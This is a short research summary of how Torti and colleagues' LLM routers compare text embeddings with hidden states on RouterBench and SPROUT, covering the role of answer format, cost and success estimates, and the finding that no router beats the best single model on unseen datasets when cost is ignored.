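Answer format explains much of the difference between text embeddings and hidden states on RouterBench. With text embeddings, 76% of a new question's nearest neighbours shared its format (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with 99.9% with hidden states. When Torti and colleagues restricted the text-based router to neighbours with the same format, its utility on RouterBench rose to 0.6974, a gain 92% as large as that from switching to hidden states. On SPROUT, the same restriction produced a gain only 27% as large. The restriction also changed which datasets the neighbours came from,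 so format may not be the only cause.

Part of the advantage comes from better cost estimates. On RouterBench, replacing only the text-based cost estimates with hidden-state estimates raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while replacing only the success estimates raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the success estimates mattered more. Replacing them raised utility from 0.7529 to 0.7709, while replacing the cost estimates raised it to 0.7560.

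None of the routers Torti and colleagues tested beats the best single model on unseen datasets when cost is ignored (λ = 0). The routers can save money on unfamiliar questions, but they can't yet identify the questions that the generally best model will get wrong and another will get right.
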